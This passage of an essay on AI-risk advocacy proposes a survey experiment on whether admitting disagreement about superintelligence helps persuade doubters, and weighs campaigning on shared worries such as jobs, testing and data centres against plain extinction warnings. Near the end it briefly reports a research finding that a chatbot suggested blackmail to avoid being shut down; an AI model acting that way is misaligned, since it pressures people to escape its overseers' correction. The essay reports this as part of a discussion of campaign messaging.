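The last three texts should all end with the same request, for example that independent experts test powerful AI systems before companies may sell them. Comparing the second and third groups would show what admitting disagreement adds. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether an advocate does better by changing the subject from superintelligence to a shared worry. Several writers should each write their own version of every message, so that the result doesn't depend on one good or bad sentence. They should also avoid comparing AI risk to pandemics or nuclear war. Rethink Priorities warned that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, although its data couldn't show whether they had.

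The advice to admit disagreement is mainly for talking to doubters, so the researchers should find people who think superintelligence will never exist. They could do this a few weeks before the experiment, in a long survey on many subjects that includes questions about AI policy. Participants would then find it harder to guess the experiment's purpose, and the survey would record their opinions before they read any of the messages.

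The main outcome measured should be support for the tests a month later. The researchers should also ask whether participants support a ban on superintelligence, because a message that raises support for testing could lower support for a ban. They should ask how likely participants think superintelligence is, whether they like the advocate and whether they would hear more. In *AI x-risk in the news*, an earlier test of news articles and videos, participants also said how likely they would be to vote for a moratorium on AI. Asking participants to sign a real petition would be better still, because few people who promise to sign one do.

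After the one-month interview, half of each group should read a sceptic's reply to the advocate. The researchers should question everyone again after six months. If admitting disagreement prepares people for the other side's arguments, the benefit should appear mainly among those who read the reply.

**How many people.** Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of two groups that support testing. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

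*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. The statements that Battiston and colleagues used changed the demand for intervention by between about 3 and 7 points, from a starting level of 64%. Detecting a rise from 64% to 71% takes about 700 people per group, but a rise from 64% to 67% takes about 3,900. The admission is only one sentence in a message that is otherwise the same, so the researchers should plan for the smaller effect.

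Researchers can recruit far fewer participants if they adjust for answers to the earlier survey. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of *r*, the adjustment multiplies the required sample size by roughly 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, they would need 51% as many people, or about 2,000 per group. If a third of participants drop out within the month, they would need to start with 3,000 per group, or 12,000 in all, which is about the size of the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Battiston and colleagues.

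For the petition, 3,000 people per group would be enough to detect a rise from 3% to 4.5% in the share who sign. Detecting a rise from 3% to 4% would take about 5,300 per group.

Finding enough doubters would be harder than paying them. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 23% of Americans thought something would prevent superhuman AI, and some of them expected governments to act. At that rate, the researchers would have to question more than 50,000 people to find 12,000 doubters. A team that couldn't afford this could drop the control group and the superintelligence warning, and compare only the two messages that are identical except for the admission. This would take 6,000 doubters and still answer the main question.

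The researchers should also test those two messages on another 6,000 people who have no settled view, because the admission might raise a doubt they didn't have before. If it helps with doubters but hurts with the undecided, advocates should use it in conversation with someone whose opinion they already know, not on a poster.

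## The case for campaigning on a shared worry

Nobody has run this experiment, and an advocate who has to write a leaflet for next week can't wait for it. The case for using a shared-worry message with doubters has four premises:

1. Many people who doubt that superintelligence will exist worry about AI anyway.
2. Admitting the disagreement costs an advocate less support than it gains.
3. The rules these people would back also reduce the danger that advocates fear most.
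4. The alliance holds when the allies' aims diverge.

All four matter, because a campaign can win plenty of support and still fail if the new rules do nothing about superintelligence or if supporters leave as soon as the advocate asks for more.

### Two rival strategies

Yudkowsky and Soares want advocates to say plainly that superintelligence could kill everyone. They think only an international halt can prevent this, and a legislator who has never heard about the risk of extinction has little reason to vote for a halt. Soares has also urged people who work on AI policy to say what they believe, because listeners react badly to a speaker who seems ashamed of his warning.

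Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a research non-profit, tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." They usually want to hear more, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) credits ControlAI's team of three with using similarly plain language to get more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures. However, the strangers may only be curious, and legislators have time in a meeting to ask questions.

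Advocates also disagree about who is still worth persuading. Some think researchers and officials who follow the debate have already made up their minds, so only the general public is left to persuade. Others reply that researchers change their views as new systems appear, and that many officials have never heard the basic arguments.

Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously but would campaign first on jobs and children. They argue that governments act when an issue matters to voters, and that people respond to dangers they can imagine facing themselves. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the well-known warnings, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues also think that most people see AI as part of a system that already works against them. They expect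 a campaign about everyday harms to turn this resentment into demand for regulation, including rules that reduce the larger risks.

A British trial supports Trippenbach and colleagues' pessimism about extinction messages more than it supports the alternative they chose. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harms scored 100 on the trial's index, job losses 58 and extinction 14. Trippenbach and colleagues had not tested any messages about the environment. The most effective everyday worry may therefore depend on the country and on which worries researchers test.

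A shared-worry message can begin as Trippenbach and colleagues advise. Suppose an advocate tells the bookkeeper that a program took her niece's clients and that the government should protect people like her. If he follows their advice, he stops there. With a shared-worry message, he adds that he expects machines to outthink people one day, that she doesn't, and that they can want the same law without settling this. She then knows what he is really afraid of. The Center for AI Safety's guide, *How to discuss AI Risks*, recommends starting with shared values and speaking plainly, which fits this approach but would fit others too.

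### What voters mean by losing control

The first premise has the best evidence. Most Americans who don't worry that AI threatens human survival still want guardrails for it, and some prominent sceptics are also worried. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who doubts that AI will do much for productivity, told *AI & Tech Brief* (Guggenheim, 2026) that AI will probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade.

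*101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI* describes interviews on doorsteps and in parks in New York and New Jersey. Of the 96 people with an opinion, only two wanted companies to develop superhuman AI under current rules or as fast as possible. The interviewer had the impression, not based on a count, that many people excited about AI thought superhuman AI was impossible but disliked the idea once they had to imagine it. A couple of people refused to imagine something they considered impossible.

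Some voters seem willing to discuss even loss of control. *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* describes a volunteer's canvassing in Manhattan in spring 2026 for Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress. In about 160 hours of canvassing since 2020, the volunteer had never seen voters respond so well to an issue. About 90% of the voters who stopped to talk had the full conversation, which included statements like "we could lose control over it". A year earlier, the volunteer would have expected to hear that AI was a word predictor or a bubble. However, only the volunteer judged how well these conversations went, and many of the voters had been to college.

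Readers of the post disputed what the voters had agreed to. One argued that ordinary people already have no control over AI, because companies, governments and employers do. By this argument, a voter who shares a worry about "loss of control" is thinking about her boss, not a machine taking over the world. The reader compared the canvasser to UFO enthusiasts who hear that astronomers are concerned about "the UFO problem" and conclude that astronomers believe in alien spaceships. Another reader disagreed, saying that people often ask whether AI will take over the world, although they take the threat to jobs more seriously.

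The word "control" is easy to misunderstand. The New York interviewer at first asked about politicians who wanted "controls on developing more powerful AI", and at least one person thought this meant politicians getting control of the AI. An advocate can avoid the confusion by asking voters who they think would lose control, and to whom. If a voter says "workers, to their bosses", she and the advocate may still share a worry about power, but the voter has not accepted that an AI might pursue aims of its own.

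The canvasser replied that UFO enthusiasts and astronomers can still campaign together for better telescopes. They could do so without discussing aliens, but they would have to discuss them when deciding where to point the telescope.

### When the admission pays

The second premise has the least direct evidence. Experiments on other subjects suggest that admitting a disagreement makes people like the speaker more but changes few minds. We can at least work out how large the gain would have to be. Let *d* be the share of doubters in an audience, *g* the support that the admission gains among them, and *l* the support it loses among everyone else. The admission pays if

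*d* × *g* > (1 − *d*) × *l*.

At most 23% of Americans think superhuman AI is impossible. If a leaflet goes to everybody, an admission must therefore win more than 3.3 percentage points among these doubters for every point it loses among everyone else. In a conversation with someone who has just said that machines will never think, the share of doubters, *d*, is 1, so any gain is enough.

Some doubters may also react badly to being told that machines will outthink us. For example, an office worker's manager might buy everyone a chatbot and raise their targets by 40%, even though she has to correct the chatbot's mistakes. She fears for her job and thinks AI is a swindle. If an advocate tells her that he expects machines to outthink us, he will sound like her manager. He might do better to start with the targets and mention his expectations later.

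### Rules that reach superintelligence

The most serious objection to a shared-worry campaign is that its supporters may get what they want and leave superintelligence untouched. Whether this happens depends on which rule the advocate asks for:

| Rule | Why a doubter might want it | Likely effect on the danger from superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests for hacking and help with viruses | Criminals and terrorists | Could reveal dangerous abilities early, if the tests also cover systems that companies use only internally |
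| Duty to report incidents | Break-ins like the one at Hugging Face | Could show that developers are losing control of their systems |
| Stronger export controls on chips | Fear of China | Slows foreign developers, not American ones |
| Refusing permission for a data centre | Water, noise and electricity bills | Small, if the company builds it elsewhere |
| Liability for cloned voices | Fraud | Almost none |
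| Age limits on companion chatbots | Children's welfare | Almost none |

The strongest public action so far has been on data centres. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states are organising against them. A petition in one small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a project, while PauseAI's largest protest drew about 300 people. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because signing a petition takes less effort than attending a protest. But it suggests that an advocate who simply follows public anger will often end up campaigning on local issues such as water bills.

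The same post argues that a narrow campaign can lead to broad rules. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died in Britain, her father campaigned against the harmful material that Instagram had shown her. The Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than that material, and ministers can keep adding to it. According to the post, rules on AI and children could likewise grow into testing, incident reporting and independent oversight, though it describes this overlap as its least proven claim. The British example is only partly encouraging, because the law grew to cover only online harms that its original supporters could recognise. To extend a law on companion chatbots to superintelligence, legislators would have to accept a danger that many of the law's supporters think is imaginary.

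An advocate can reduce this problem by choosing the rule first and then looking for a worry that supports it. The canvasser did something like this, steering conversations away from a ban on chatbots giving medical advice and towards making companies accountable for mass damage. Independent testing is a good candidate, because Engagious found support for it among people who weren't worried about catastrophe. But Brandon Houghton, an OpenAI employee, has warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced systems into private use, where no outsider examines them. Companies could then use a dangerous model they never sold to develop the next one.

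Yudkowsky and Soares would probably say that even the best rules in the table are far too weak, because testing a superintelligence doesn't make it safe. The disagreement is partly about whether there will be warning signs before a system becomes too dangerous to stop. If there are, tests and incident reports could persuade people who now see no reason for a halt. If the first sign of trouble is a system that nobody can stop, these rules will have achieved very little.

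### What four coalitions left open

Advocates have already formed several alliances with people who disagree with them, although none was a pure test of a shared-worry message.

People could sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI while disagreeing about how large the risk was, when it would arrive and what anyone should do about it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could sign it and continue building AI. The statement was unlikely to split its supporters because it asked nothing specific of them. It received enormous press coverage, but Trippenbach and colleagues found little strong evidence that it increased public interest in regulation. A letter two months earlier had specifically called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Semafor notes that Silicon Valley did not heed it.

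The statement's comparison with nuclear war may have put off people who would otherwise have supported action on AI. But Rethink Priorities also says that without the comparison, people may think the warning is about something milder, such as lost jobs. Advocates with a shared-worry message can leave the comparison out, because they are not trying to prove that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war.

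The signatories of the October 2025 statement on superintelligence agreed on a demand but could have different reasons for it. They had to want at least a temporary prohibition on developing superintelligence, but they did not have to think it was near or that it would kill anyone. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Prince Harry wrote that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it", which could refer to jobs as easily as to extinction.

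The signatories did not agree on what they were demanding. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reported a call for a ban. But one supporter quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Eleven months later, Sanders and Casar announced a bill for a permanent ban. Anyone who had signed believing the prohibition was temporary would have to decide whether to support a permanent one.

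In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the United States government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Signers didn't have to agree on whether it ever would, and their comments differed widely (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed" and thought it might never be needed. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's pursuit of smarter-than-human machines "insane and suicidal". Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Luke Bennett of Anthropic saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down".

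OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within about a day, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman also said the world might have to "pace the rate of AI development", but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) connects his change of tone with the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed a week before the letter. The letter is also poor evidence about doubters, because nearly everyone who signed it works on advanced AI. It shows that people can agree to build a way to slow AI development while disagreeing about when to use it, a disagreement they will have to face when somebody wants to slow down.

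The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders had endorsed a declaration with headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". Labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed. The newspaper noted that these allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. The science presenter Hank Green is a clearer example of an ally who doubts them. ControlAI sponsored an episode of his programme *SciShow* that drew 1.8 million views, although Green says he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He can say this openly and still help inform people about the risks. But because ControlAI paid for the episode, it doesn't show that doubters will campaign without payment.

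None of these alliances has yet had to choose between its members' aims, so they are weak evidence for or against the fourth premise. The canvasser expects a split if a complete halt to AI becomes realistic, because a halt would now cause a recession. People who joined to protect jobs would then oppose those who joined to prevent extinction. The bookkeeper might support safety tests but refuse to risk her savings on a halt. Her refusal would matter less if the tests were already law, although she might also vote for a politician who promised to repeal them.

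### Choosing a message by poll

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of several AI companies, objects to how advocates choose their messages. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he deeply disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction but respects their honesty. He is concerned about organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. Before accepting an argument against AI, he considers whether the speaker holds a consistent position or is just promoting whatever might sway people at the moment.

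Some advocates recommend something close to what Ng describes. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recommends that campaigners continually track which harms are gaining public attention and test their wording by measuring petition clicks. It says this doesn't require stirring up outrage, but also reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had little success with one about a chatbot that suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", using a detail from the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

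Testing a message isn't dishonest in itself. A hospital may test two truthful leaflets to see which gets more people vaccinated. The problem is campaigning on a worry the advocate doesn't have. If he thinks data centres do little harm but talks about their water use because that message tests well, he is doing what Ng objects to. He may also be spreading a mistake, since Ng argues that the public already overestimates the environmental damage data centres do. Campaigning on a shared worry rules out this pretence, because the advocate by definition holds the worry too. Ng could still fairly object if the advocate exaggerated it.

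If an advocate sincerely worries about jobs but never mentions that his main fear is extinction, people who trusted him may feel used when somebody finds his old posts. Opponents have a motive to look for them. Political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump already call the movement "doomers", and journalists have reported which campaign groups pay for videos. If he tells people about his main fear from the start, there is much less to expose.

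How well this protects him depends on how much he admits. If he expects everyone to be dead within ten years, "I think machines might outthink us one day" greatly understates his view. An accurate version would be, "I think this could kill us all, and you think that's silly, but we both want somebody to check whether these programs can help make a virus." That is nearly the plain warning Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, followed by a request the bookkeeper can accept.
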